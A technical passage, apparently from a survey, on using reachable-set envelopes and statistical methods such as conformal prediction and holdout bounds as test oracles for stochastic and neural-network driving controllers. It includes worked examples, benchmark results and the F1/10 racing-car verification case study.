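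Widening the bounds doesn't solve the problem. With bounds of 5.5 to 8.5 m/s², about 5% of runs still contain a draw outside them. Bounds of 5 to 9 m/s² reduce this to about one run in 800, but a car that reacts after 0.6 s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops at 52 m, so the envelope reaches the obstacle. A real run would need an average braking rate below about 5.3 m/s² to get that far. A single draw is that low about once in 4,000 times, and 20 such draws in a row are practically impossible. The automaton doesn't represent these probabilities, so it still includes runs that brake at the lowest rate at every step.

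If the tester sets no limits of their own and allows any braking the car can physically produce, the braking range starts at zero. The model then includes a car that never brakes and reaches the obstacle after 2.5 s, so a real car that does the same stays inside the envelope until it hits the obstacle.

The opposite simplification is to verify only the most probable action, here 7 m/s². *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) attributes this approach to an earlier verification method, but builds its own model from every action with a nonzero probability. This keeps the model finite and preserves the probabilities when the controller chooses from a short list of actions. If the controller draws from a normal distribution, every braking rate is possible, so the tester first has to group the rates.

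*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states for a similar reason. A neural policy can assign different probabilities to an action in neighbouring states, so the model, called an *interval Markov decision process*, stores a range of probabilities for each group. An algorithm can then bound the probability of an error from every allowed starting state. The bound applies to the policy as a whole and doesn't show whether a particular run was faulty.

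### Envelopes for a stated share of the runs

Another remedy is to replace the set of all possible states with a *probabilistic reachable tube*, an envelope that a run stays inside from start to finish with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. In *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the planner surrounds a planned path with such a tube, enlarges each obstacle by the tube's radius, and shrinks the goal by the same amount. If the planned path satisfies these stricter conditions, every run that stays in the tube satisfies the original ones.

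The probability has to refer to the whole run. If a tester builds a separate 95% set for each of 20 moments, and the errors at those moments are independent, only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) stay inside all 20 sets. Errors in a car's position are strongly correlated from one moment to the next, so the true figure would be higher, but the tester can't assume it is 95%.

If the tester knows the distribution and how the draws are related, she can calculate the tube directly. When the policy draws a new rate every tenth of a second, the standard deviation of the position two seconds after braking begins is 0.26 m, and 99% of runs are within 0.66 m of the average (again for a fixed reaction time). If the policy instead draws one rate and keeps it for the whole run, the standard deviation rises to 1.0 m, and 99% of runs are within 2.6 m of the average. The probability of each action is the same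 in both cases, so a tester who looks only at the policy's output at one moment can't tell which tube she needs.

For a driving policy in a simulator, nobody can do this calculation by hand. *Conformal prediction* needs only recorded runs. The tester first chooses a score that measures how unusual a run is, such as its largest distance from a predicted path. She then records *n* fresh runs, called calibration runs, and sorts their scores. To cover a share 1 − α of new runs, she takes the score with rank

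*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its score is no higher than the 95th with a probability of at least 95%. This works for any distribution and any score, however poor the prediction, but a poor prediction gives a wide envelope. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, *k* is larger than *n*, and the method gives no finite 95% envelope.

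The choice of score determines the envelope's shape. If the score is the largest distance from the predicted path, the envelope is a band of constant width, with the same fault as a fixed tolerance around one expected run. Dividing each error by a typical error for that moment before taking the largest lets the envelope widen over time, while one score still covers the whole run.

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) combine this idea with set propagation. They simulate many runs and train a neural network to predict a whole run from its starting state. A reachability tool then computes every output the network can produce from the allowed starting states. They use calibration runs to measure how far real runs stray from the predictions, and add a zonotope of that size to the computed set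 with a Minkowski sum. A new run lies inside the resulting set with at least the chosen probability.

One of their examples is a quadcopter with 12 variables, a neural-network controller and random noise in its motion. They used 20,000 calibration runs to compute a 99.99% envelope over 100 time steps, and all 10,000 runs in a separate check stayed inside it. An earlier method calibrated each variable separately at each time step. To reach the same probability for the whole run, that method would have had to divide the permitted 0.01% of misses among 1,200 combinations of variable and time step, which would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs.

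In another experiment with the same quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues multiplied the noise variance by 2.2 and checked 10,000 runs against an envelope calibrated for only 70% of the original runs, and all 10,000 stayed inside. The change did show in the calibration scores, since only about 50% of the new runs scored below the 70% threshold. But the computed set already left enough room for the extra noise, even before the method added the zonotope. The guarantee only sets a minimum share of runs inside the envelope, so it still holds, but an oracle with this envelope would miss a large increase in randomness.

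The successor, *PCA-DDReach* by Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), makes the added zonotope smaller. The earlier method set an error allowance for each variable separately, with equal room on both sides of the prediction. *PCA-DDReach* centres the allowance on the average error and rotates it to match the directions in which the errors vary, much as the slanted hexagon follows the link between position and speed. It also replaces the single large network with small ones that each predict a short piece of the run directly from the starting state.

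Hashemi and colleagues tried this on a car powertrain, a hybrid system with 27 variables and three modes. They used 400 small networks for 4,000 time steps and 10,000 runs for calibration. This is evidence that the approach can handle mode switches, because the tester needs only recorded runs and never has to intersect a set with a guard. But the tester loses part of what a hybrid automaton provides, since she can't tell from the prediction network which mode the car was in when it left the envelope.

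Researchers have since changed both the prediction and the shape of the set. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the errors of a simple fitted model and propagates zonotopes through it. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) drops zonotopes and trains a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to remove noise from states recorded at a given moment. The model restores states like those in its training data well and other states badly, so its error can serve as the score. This score worked for a chemical reaction model with 8,192 variables and gave the tightest sets of all the scores tested. Such a set doesn't have to be convex, so it could in principle leave out an obstacle that cars pass on either side. The diffusion model is part of the oracle, and the paper doesn't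 test a diffusion policy.

### How many runs a verdict needs

A run that leaves a 95% envelope does not necessarily indicate a fault, because the envelope excludes 5% of ordinary runs. An unchanged controller has about a 64% chance of leaving the envelope at least once in 20 runs.

The tester therefore has to judge a batch of runs by its number of exits. In 300 runs, she should expect about 15 exits from a 95% envelope, and 23 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one batch in thirty. The expected number is uncertain because the envelope was calibrated on a random sample of runs. With 1,000 calibration runs, the true exit rate of a nominal 95% envelope usually lies between 3.6% and 6.4%, and she should allow for this range before blaming the controller.

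Counting runs also distinguishes the two policies that got the same verdict. If the tester calibrates an inner envelope to contain 90% of an approved policy's runs and an outer one to contain 99%, about 9% of that policy's runs should fall between the two. If 30% of a new version's runs fall there, its behavior has changed, even if none of them leaves the outer envelope.

For an envelope that good runs should practically never leave, the tester needs to know how much a clean record proves. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare several methods, of which the *holdout method* is the simplest. The tester fixes the envelope, records *M* new independent runs and counts the exits, *k*. The upper limit for the true exit rate is the largest *e* for which

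Σ C(*M*, *j*) *e*ʲ(1 − *e*)ᴹ⁻ʲ ≥ β,

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*, and 1 − β is the confidence. If there are no exits, this simplifies to *e* = 1 − β^(1/*M*). For 300 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.99%. One exit in 300 raises it to 1.6%, and three exits raise it to 2.6%.

| To show with 95% confidence that the exit rate is at most | Runs needed with no exit | Runs needed with one exit |
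|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Several studies of flaky tests use ten runs, but ten clean runs are compatible with an exit rate of up to 26%. The tester also has to choose the number of runs in advance. If she restarts the batch after every exit until she gets 300 clean runs in a row, any controller will eventually pass.

These numbers apply to one scenario. For a benchmark with 220 scenarios, like Bench2Drive, 299 runs of each add up to 65,780. Picking a random scenario for each of 299 runs takes far fewer runs and bounds the average exit rate over the benchmark at 1%. But a controller that always leaves the envelope in one scenario and never in the others has an average exit rate of only 0.45%, and 299 random runs would miss that failure about one time in four.

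Dietrich and colleagues compared the holdout method with conformal prediction on a simulated oscillator, using a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. The holdout method bounded the exit rate at 2.3% with 1,500 new runs and at 0.7% with 15,000. Conformal prediction gave bounds of 2.8% and 0.8% for the same numbers of runs. Its bounds are slightly looser because the tester must choose the permitted exit rate before seeing any results, and correcting for a later choice weakens the guarantee.

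Conformal prediction also resizes the envelope to match the permitted rate. In another comparison with a permitted rate of 5%, it shrank a set that had contained more than 95% of the runs. An oracle that uses the smaller set will fail more runs in which the controller did nothing wrong. The holdout method does not change the envelope, so it is the better choice when the envelope comes from physics or a specification. Conformal prediction is more useful when the tester has a rough prediction and no envelope yet.

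### Comparing two random controllers

If an earlier version of the controller is available, the tester can compare the two versions directly. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* calls two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if, given the same input, the distance between their runs is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can estimate ε with conformal prediction, using the distance between a pair of runs as the score.

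This relation allows a safety margin to be transferred from one controller to the other. Suppose the first controller keeps at least *c* metres from every obstacle with 95% probability, and the two controllers are (ε, 5%)-conformant. The second controller then keeps at least *c* − ε metres away with at least 90% probability, because each of the two conditions fails in at most 5% of runs.

But a random policy may not conform even to itself. Suppose a policy draws its braking rate uniformly between 6 and 8 m/s² and keeps it for the whole run. The rates in two independent runs will be within 0.2 m/s² of each other only 19% of the time. A tester who compared the policy with an exact copy would conclude that the two are far apart.

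Measures that compare whole distributions don't have this problem, since they give a distance of zero between a policy and its copy. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* argues against these measures for a different reason. If one car always brakes at 7.00 m/s² and another always at 7.01, their distributions don't overlap, so a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite, even though no passenger could feel the difference.

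That objection is fair if the tester wants to transfer a margin from one controller to another. But if she wants to know whether an update has made late reactions more common, she has to compare frequencies. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* does this for one requirement at a time, by testing whether two systems satisfy it with nearly equal probability. One case study compares the settling times of two lane-keeping controllers, one of which is a neural network. For the two braking policies, the requirement could be "the car stops before 45 m", which they violate in 0.1% and 30% of runs, so even a small sample would tell them apart.

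### Events that are too rare to see

Suppose a policy fails to brake in one run in 1,000. The probability that 300 runs contain no such failure is 74%. A batch with no failures would correctly indicate that the exit rate is below 1%, but a crash rate of 0.1% would still be far too high for driving on the road.

An envelope that omits the rare run without braking is a good oracle, since the car will leave the envelope and fail the test if that run ever occurs. But the same envelope would mislead a tester who concluded that the policy is safe because it doesn't overlap the obstacle.

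Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how bad this can get. A guarantee that an envelope omits at most 1% of runs doesn't limit how far away the omitted runs are. Liu and colleagues asked how many random runs it takes to find every part of the reachable set to within a distance *r*. They proved that no method can guarantee this with confidence 1 − δ from fewer than

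e^(*nLT*) *R*ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ *r*ⁿ) · ln(1/(2δ))

runs for every system in the class they considered. Here *n* is the number of variables, *R* is the radius of the start set, *T* is the duration, and *L* limits how quickly neighbouring runs can drift apart.

For a six-variable system like the bicycle model, the formula requires about 18,000 runs to locate the set to a tenth of the start set's radius with 95% confidence, if neighbouring runs hardly drift apart. If the gaps between them can grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, it requires about 7.3 million. These are worst cases, and a particular car may need far fewer. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the starting states to find extreme results. This helped on a simulated robot arm, but the number of runs still rose steeply with the number of variables.

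Their theory assumes that all the randomness is in the starting state. A policy that redraws its action adds a new random number at every step, so repeated runs are unlikely to find all its rare behaviour. Exit counts also treat a 1 cm exit the same as a crash. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore suggests also reporting the average over the worst few percent of runs. This average measures how severe the worst observed runs are, but it can't account for bad runs that never occurred in testing.

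### When the conditions change

Like the coverage bound for fitted models, these guarantees hold only for new runs from the same source as the old ones. Hashemi and colleagues calibrated an envelope to contain 77% of the runs of an unstable oscillator. When they increased the noise, only 56.5% of the new runs stayed inside.

*Robust conformal prediction* guards against this by choosing a higher rank. The tester states the largest change she expects, measured by the *total variation distance* τ, the biggest difference in any one event's probability between the old and new distributions. She adds τ to the coverage she wants before calculating the rank. For the oscillator, Hashemi and colleagues allowed for a change of 22.5 percentage points, so they used an envelope for 99.5% of the original runs. It contained 95.9% of the runs with more noise.

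In the powertrain experiment, with a target of 95% and a change of up to 4 points, the method takes the 9,902nd smallest of the 10,000 calibration scores. Without a change, it would take the 9,501st. If the change could be 5 points or more, no score is high enough to guarantee 95%.

τ is hard to know. Hashemi and colleagues could estimate it from 300,000 simulated runs because they had created the change themselves. A tester with that many runs under the new conditions could calibrate a new envelope on them instead. Without them, she has to guess how different the simulator, weather or traffic will be, and a change that barely affects most runs can still make a rare failure ten times as common. A failure rate can rise from 0.1% to 1% with a total variation distance of only 0.9 percentage points.

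### Experiments with random policies

No published experiment appears to have used a reachable-set oracle to judge a learned driving policy that samples its actions, whether from a normal distribution or with a diffusion model. The closest studies each lack one part of this combination.

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* compares two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, but neither samples its actions. One was trained to imitate a driver and the other was trained with a learned safety function. Each drove a 180-degree left turn 1,000 times. The randomness described was in the car's starting state, which was up to 1 unit (presumably metres) from the middle of the lane and up to 0.4 radians off course. Conformal prediction used 700 pairs of runs to estimate a distance that 95% of pairs should stay within. The estimate was 1.88, and 96% of the other 300 pairs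 were within it.

The calibration worked, but the result doesn't establish that the second controller is safe. The car was required to stay within 2.25 of the middle of the lane. In 5% of runs, it starts more than 0.95 from the middle, so the margin that the first controller keeps in 95% of runs is at most 1.30. Subtracting 1.88 leaves a margin of at most −0.58, so the transferred guarantee allows the second car to be at least 2.83 from the middle.

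In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a generative policy for a robot arm rather than a car. The policy uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that builds a movement in several small steps. They wanted to know how much the commanded movement changes when the camera shifts slightly. During training, they propagated zonotopes through the part of the policy that follows image processing and rewarded the policy for keeping the resulting sets small.

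For the final guarantee, they drew one random camera position for each calibration run, recorded the largest change in any commanded action, and applied the conformal rank formula to these changes. Training with sets gave a smaller guaranteed limit on the change than the three alternatives, and the robot could still do its tasks. However, the policy in this experiment computes one movement for each image and state, so the randomness came entirely from the camera. The guarantee also covers only changes in the commands, and a small change in a command can still greatly change where the arm ends up.

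*TubeDAgger* (2025) comes close to the idea of an oracle. It builds a probabilistic tube around the states that a trained expert policy visits, and uses the tube to reduce how often the expert steps in while another policy learns. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (2025), which names autonomous driving as a motivation, analyses when a diffusion policy keeps a simple linear system stable. It considers only the policy's deterministic behaviour and leaves the randomness to future work.

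Until someone runs the direct experiment, a tester can avoid the randomness by feeding the policy's recorded actions into the vehicle model. A single run is then enough to show that the vehicle didn't respond as it should. But the test no longer checks the actions themselves, so a run in which the policy draws "don't brake" stays inside the envelope.

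## Can the neural network be included in the hybrid automaton?

A neural network that doesn't draw its actions at random is a fixed function, so a tester who has its weights can put the network into the model in place of a specification such as "reacts within 0.2 to 0.6 s". The resulting *predictive envelope* contains everything that the vehicle with this controller can do from the allowed starting states. It can be much tighter than an envelope that must cover every controller that meets the specification.

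### One control cycle at a time

Driving software usually reads its sensors at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the two steps that the computation repeats for each interval. First, the program computes a set containing every command the network could give in any of the current states. Then it moves the vehicle's states forward to the next reading, with the command held constant. The resulting set of states is the starting set for the next interval.

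A car that updates its command every 0.1 s goes through 50 cycles in a five-second test, so small errors in the first step can build up. If each cycle made the set 1% too wide and nothing shrank it again, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 cycles and 145 times its correct width after 500.

### Losing the link between state and action

The largest errors often arise where the two steps meet. Suppose a car is up to 1 m to the left or right of the middle of its lane. Every half second, a small network reads the offset *x* and commands a sideways speed *u* in m/s. It has two neurons of the common type called *ReLU*, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

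*u* = −ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

If the car is on the left (positive *x*), only the first neuron is active, and on the right only the second is. Either way *u* = −*x*, so the car steers back towards the middle. After half a second its new offset is *x* + 0.5*u* = 0.5*x*, so the range of possible offsets shrinks from ±1 m to ±0.5 m.

Now suppose a program stores the range of *x* and the range of *u* separately. Both ranges are exactly −1 to 1, but when the program combines them, it gets offsets of up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 m. To reach 1.5 m, a car would have to be 1 m too far left and receive the command to go further left, which the network gives only to cars on the right. The computed range grows by half in every cycle, although the real car gets closer to the middle each time.

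The remedy is to record how much of *u* comes from *x*. Zonotopes can do this, because several quantities can share the same factor β. Let *x* = β₁, with β₁ between −1 and 1 as before. Over this range, the line ½*z* + ¼ approximates ReLU(*z*) with an error of at most ¼, so each neuron adds one new factor for its error:

ReLU(*x*) = ½β₁ + ¼ + ¼β₂ and ReLU(−*x*) = −½β₁ + ¼ + ¼β₃.

Subtracting the first from the second gives *u* = −β₁ − ¼β₂ + ¼β₃. The new offset is then

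β₁ + ½*u* = ½β₁ − ⅛β₂ + ⅛β₃,

which lies between −0.75 and 0.75 m. This program allows commands from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s, a wider range than the first program's, and still gets a range of offsets half as wide, because half of β₁ cancels.

| Largest possible offset | Start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 m | 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0.03 m |
| Computed with the link | 1 m | 0.75 m | 0.56 m | 0.24 m |
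| Computed without the link | 1 m | 1.50 m | 2.25 m | 7.59 m |

After two and a half seconds, the envelope without the link extends past the edges of most roads, so it is useless as an oracle.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) builds its method on such shared factors, which it treats as named symbols. The symbols also help the program estimate which directions of the input set affect the result most, and so where to split the set. In the lane example, splitting the set at the middle of the lane removes the remaining error, because each neuron is then always active or always inactive within each part. Without the shared factors, the same split reduces the computed offset only from 1.5 to 1 m, so the set still doesn't shrink.

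Another way to keep the link between state and command is to treat the network and vehicle as a single function from the current state to the next one and bound that function directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to do this with a general-purpose network verifier. However, this method computes a separate range for each variable, so the reachable set at the end of every cycle is a box. This loses the links between position and speed, and the wrapping effect returns.

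### Passing a set through the layers

Real networks have many neurons in several layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. For ReLU networks, a program can in principle compute the exact set of outputs by splitting the input set at every neuron that is active for some inputs and inactive for others, because the network is linear on each piece. But *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling et al., 2022) points out that *v* neurons can produce up to 2ᵛ pieces, which is about a trillion for 40 neurons.

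Most programs therefore enclose the outputs layer by layer. For each neuron, they

1. apply the layer's weights to the incoming set, which is exact because this step is linear,
2. find the smallest and largest input *l* and *h* that the neuron can receive,
3. replace the neuron's function with a simpler one that is close to it between *l* and *h*, and
4. enlarge the result by the greatest difference between the two functions.

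A ReLU neuron needs no approximation if *l* and *h* have the same sign. Otherwise, the usual line has slope *h*/(*h* − *l*), and its error is at most −*hl*/(2(*h* − *l*)) in either direction. With *l* = −1 and *h* = 1, these formulas give the slope of ½ and error of ¼ from the lane example. As with nonlinear equations of motion, the error is smaller for narrower sets.

Kochdumper and colleagues replace the line with a parabola. The resulting sets are *polynomial zonotopes*, in which the factors β may also appear as squares and products, so the sets can be curved and non-convex. For the same neuron, the parabola ¼(*z* + 1)² is never below ReLU and exceeds it by at most ¼, so the band of possible error is half as wide as with the line. In the lane example, this reduces the largest offset after one cycle from 0.75 to 0.625 m. However, each layer lengthens the list of generators, and the program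 has to shorten it again.

### Turning the network into an automaton

These methods keep the network outside the hybrid automaton and evaluate it once per cycle. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) puts the network inside the automaton. It works for neurons with smooth activation functions such as the *sigmoid*, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

It relies on the fact that the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. Take a neuron with input *z* and let *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*), where *t* is an artificial time that has nothing to do with the vehicle's clock. At *t* = 0, *g* is σ(0) = 0.5 whatever the input is. From there it changes at the rate

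*ġ* = *z g*(1 − *g*),

and at *t* = 1 it has reached σ(*z*), the neuron's output. A reachability program that can follow a car for a second can therefore also follow a neuron.

Each layer becomes a mode that lasts for one unit of artificial time. Its invariant is *t* ≤ 1 and its guard is *t* = 1, so the automaton has to switch exactly when *t* reaches 1. The reset applies the next layer's weights to the current neuron values to get the new inputs, sets every *g* back to 0.5 and restarts the clock. After the last layer, the automaton passes the output to the vehicle model, whose own variables must stay constant while the network is being evaluated.

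Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two sigmoid neurons and two inputs:

*u* = 3σ(0.3*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.2).

If *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, both neurons receive an input of 0.9. Both values of *g* rise from 0.5 to 0.711, and the output is 8 · 0.711 = 5.69. If *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 2, the inputs are 1.4 and 1.5, and the output is 6.49. All the weights are positive, so for *x*₁ from 2 to 3 and *x*₂ from 1 to 2, the output lies between 5.69 and 6.49. The automaton has the same range of outputs.

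The translation is exact, and any over-approximation comes from the reachability program that runs on the automaton. It also let Ivanov and colleagues use existing reachability programs unchanged. Computing time grew linearly with the number of layers, whereas it grew exponentially for a rival method based on integer optimisation. Wide layers are harder to handle. A network with *N* neurons per layer adds 2*N* variables to the model, one for each neuron's value and one for its input, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that such high-dimensional automata are hard to analyse. The translation does not cover ReLU networks because their activation function is not smooth.

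In their first experiments, Ivanov and colleagues verified a controller with two layers of 16 neurons for "Mountain Car", a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb another. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. The proof correctly failed for the last interval, since a simulation from its far end scored only 88.

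### What current tools can prove

The yearly comparison of reachability tools has a separate category for neural controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware. CORA passes polynomial zonotopes through the network, JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach and immrax use linear bounds. None of them uses Verisig's translation.

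The table gives the time each of three tools took for a proof. Hidden layers are those between a network's inputs and outputs.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a slowing car | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
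| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The cruise-control benchmark is the closest to a driving test. The controlled car travels at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind another car that suddenly slows down. The tools have to prove that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, and they do so within seconds of computing time.

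Networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The two robot controllers have the same number of neurons, but the second was trained on whole sets of inputs so that small differences in the input would change its output less. CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the first. A developer who expects to need an envelope can therefore make verification much easier by training the network this way.

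Results for the quadrotor depended heavily on the tool and the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach found a proof only after the starting ranges were reduced from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

Two benchmarks remained unsolved on their full starting sets. In one, a cart balances a pole and receives a new command every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 cycles. CORA solved it with the starting ranges of four variables each narrowed to 40% of their width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that errors build up over the many cycles. The other is spacecraft docking, where they blame the curved shape of the speed limit the spacecraft must respect. That is probably not the whole explanation, since CORA's reachable set also exploded while the simulated runs looked stable, and a simpler speed limit would not prevent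 that.

The cycle time has to be right too. Unlike the other tools, immrax models the network as updating its command continuously. In a benchmark with a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range in time if the controller holds each command for 0.05 s. In a simulated run with continuous updates, the pendulum did not reach the range in time. A test that uses an envelope computed with the wrong cycle time could therefore fail a correct controller or pass a faulty one.

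Progress has been slow recently. In the report on the 2025 competition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2024 and counted only one more verified case. In 2026, the returning tools proved essentially the same cases. The main improvement was in speed, as JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

### A racing car in a hallway

All these controllers receive the vehicle's state directly, as if from a perfect sensor. In an older experiment, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied Verisig to a controller that reads a real sensor, and then used the controller to drive an F1/10, a small racing model that steers itself through hallways with right-angle turns. A network turned laser range sensor readings into a steering command ten times a second, and the car's speed settled at about 2.4 m/s.

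The sensor sends out up to 1,081 rays and measures how far each one travels, up to 5 m, before it hits something. To include the sensor in the model, the researchers wrote an equation for each ray. If the nearest point of a wall is *d* metres away and the ray leaves at an angle φ from that direction, the reading is *d*/cos φ.

This formula causes two difficulties. First, the readings of rays almost parallel to a wall are extremely sensitive to the car's heading. If a wall is 0.75 m away and a ray points 80° away from the perpendicular to it, turning the car by one degree changes the reading from 4.32 to 4.79 m. The same turn changes the reading of a ray pointing straight at the wall by only a tenth of a millimetre. Second, near a corner, a ray may hit any of up to four walls, depending on the car's position and heading. If the current set of states allows a ray to hit several walls, each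 becomes a separate branch, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues trained their networks in simulation with two reinforcement learning methods, DDPG and TD3. The networks had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons and used 21, 41 or 61 rays. The researchers rewarded the car for not crashing, and also penalised strong steering because smooth controllers are easier to verify. They aimed to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during 7 s of driving that includes a turn. The proof had to cover a 20 cm range of starting positions, which they divided into pieces of 0.5 cm or less.

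They then ran each of the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was.

| Controllers with 21 rays | Verified | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 layers of 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
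| DDPG, 2 layers of 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 layers of 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 layers of 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

With 41 rays, Verisig handled the smaller network on 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range and had not finished the other 2 after 24 hours. It failed on the larger network with 41 rays and on both networks with 61. Ivanov and colleagues summarise the limits as roughly 40 rays and 250 neurons, but no single network reached both.

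The successful proofs were slow. Each piece of the 41-ray problem took 3.3 hours on average, so the whole range would take about two weeks on a single processor core. The network accounted for only 5 to 12% of the computing time in the verified cases. Most of the rest went into the model of the car, especially its sensor.

With the reflective surfaces covered, verified controllers crashed the real car in 6 of 70 runs, despite a proof that they would never come within 0.3 m of a wall. They avoided a crash in 91% of runs and the unverified controllers in 90%, so the results don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions. With the surfaces uncovered, the figures were 67% and 58%, and two verified controllers crashed in 18 of their 20 runs.

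The explanation is that the sensor model left out a kind of faulty reading, so the proofs didn't cover it. When a ray hits a shiny surface, it can bounce away, and the sensor then reports that nothing is there. Ivanov and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting five random rays near the turn in simulation. One of the verified DDPG controllers then stayed safe in only 24% of runs, while two TD3 controllers stayed safe in 75% and 83%. This ranking roughly matches the one on the real car.

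Adding missing rays to the model would make the proof more realistic but much harder. There are 20,349 ways to lose 5 of 21 rays, and a different set could be missing in every cycle. A correct envelope for these controllers would also reach the walls, because the controllers do crash when rays are missing. The researchers tried and failed to train a network that copes with missing rays.

### What an oracle gains from it

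For a small, fixed network with few inputs, a tester can get a tight envelope without guessing or fitting the controller's behaviour. A run that leaves the envelope shows that the vehicle, the sensors or the installed software differs from the model. This check would have caught the reflections in the hallway, because a car with a verified controller had to leave the envelope before it could hit a wall.

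This envelope, like one fitted to the controller's own runs, includes the controller's faulty behavior. If a training mistake reversed the signs in the lane example, the car would steer away from the middle of the lane. Starting 1 m off, it would be 7.6 m off after five cycles. The envelope would predict the same offset, so the run would pass. Only the separate check of the envelope against the road edges would reveal the fault.

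The networks that drive cars are also far larger than those in the competition. Sasaki and colleagues describe the benchmark networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The quadrotor's network has about 9,000 weights. According to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), the trend in driving is towards end-to-end networks, which turn camera pixels directly into driving commands. A modest 640-by-480-pixel colour image consists of 921,600 numbers, about 77,000 times the benchmark maximum of 12 inputs.

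Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap. Programs that check a network in isolation, for one set of inputs at a time, already handle much larger networks than those in the competition. The loop is harder because each cycle starts from a slightly inflated set and the vehicle and sensor models add errors of their own. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to shorten the loop by also working backwards from the states of interest, so that the forward and backward computations can meet in the middle. This improves performance, but the computation required still rises steeply with the number of variables.

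Researchers have so far verified only restricted versions of the problem for controllers that use cameras. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) includes a braking car in CARLA, but replaces the camera with a second network that generates an image from the car's state. *Testing Between the Test Cases* bounds the steering command in poor visibility for one image at a time, and uses the vehicle's dynamics to relate that bound to continuous driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that formal verification of end-to-end systems is much less developed than benchmark testing, and that the public evidence for their safety is still mainly benchmark scores.

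## Where do continuous dynamics describe a neural component badly?

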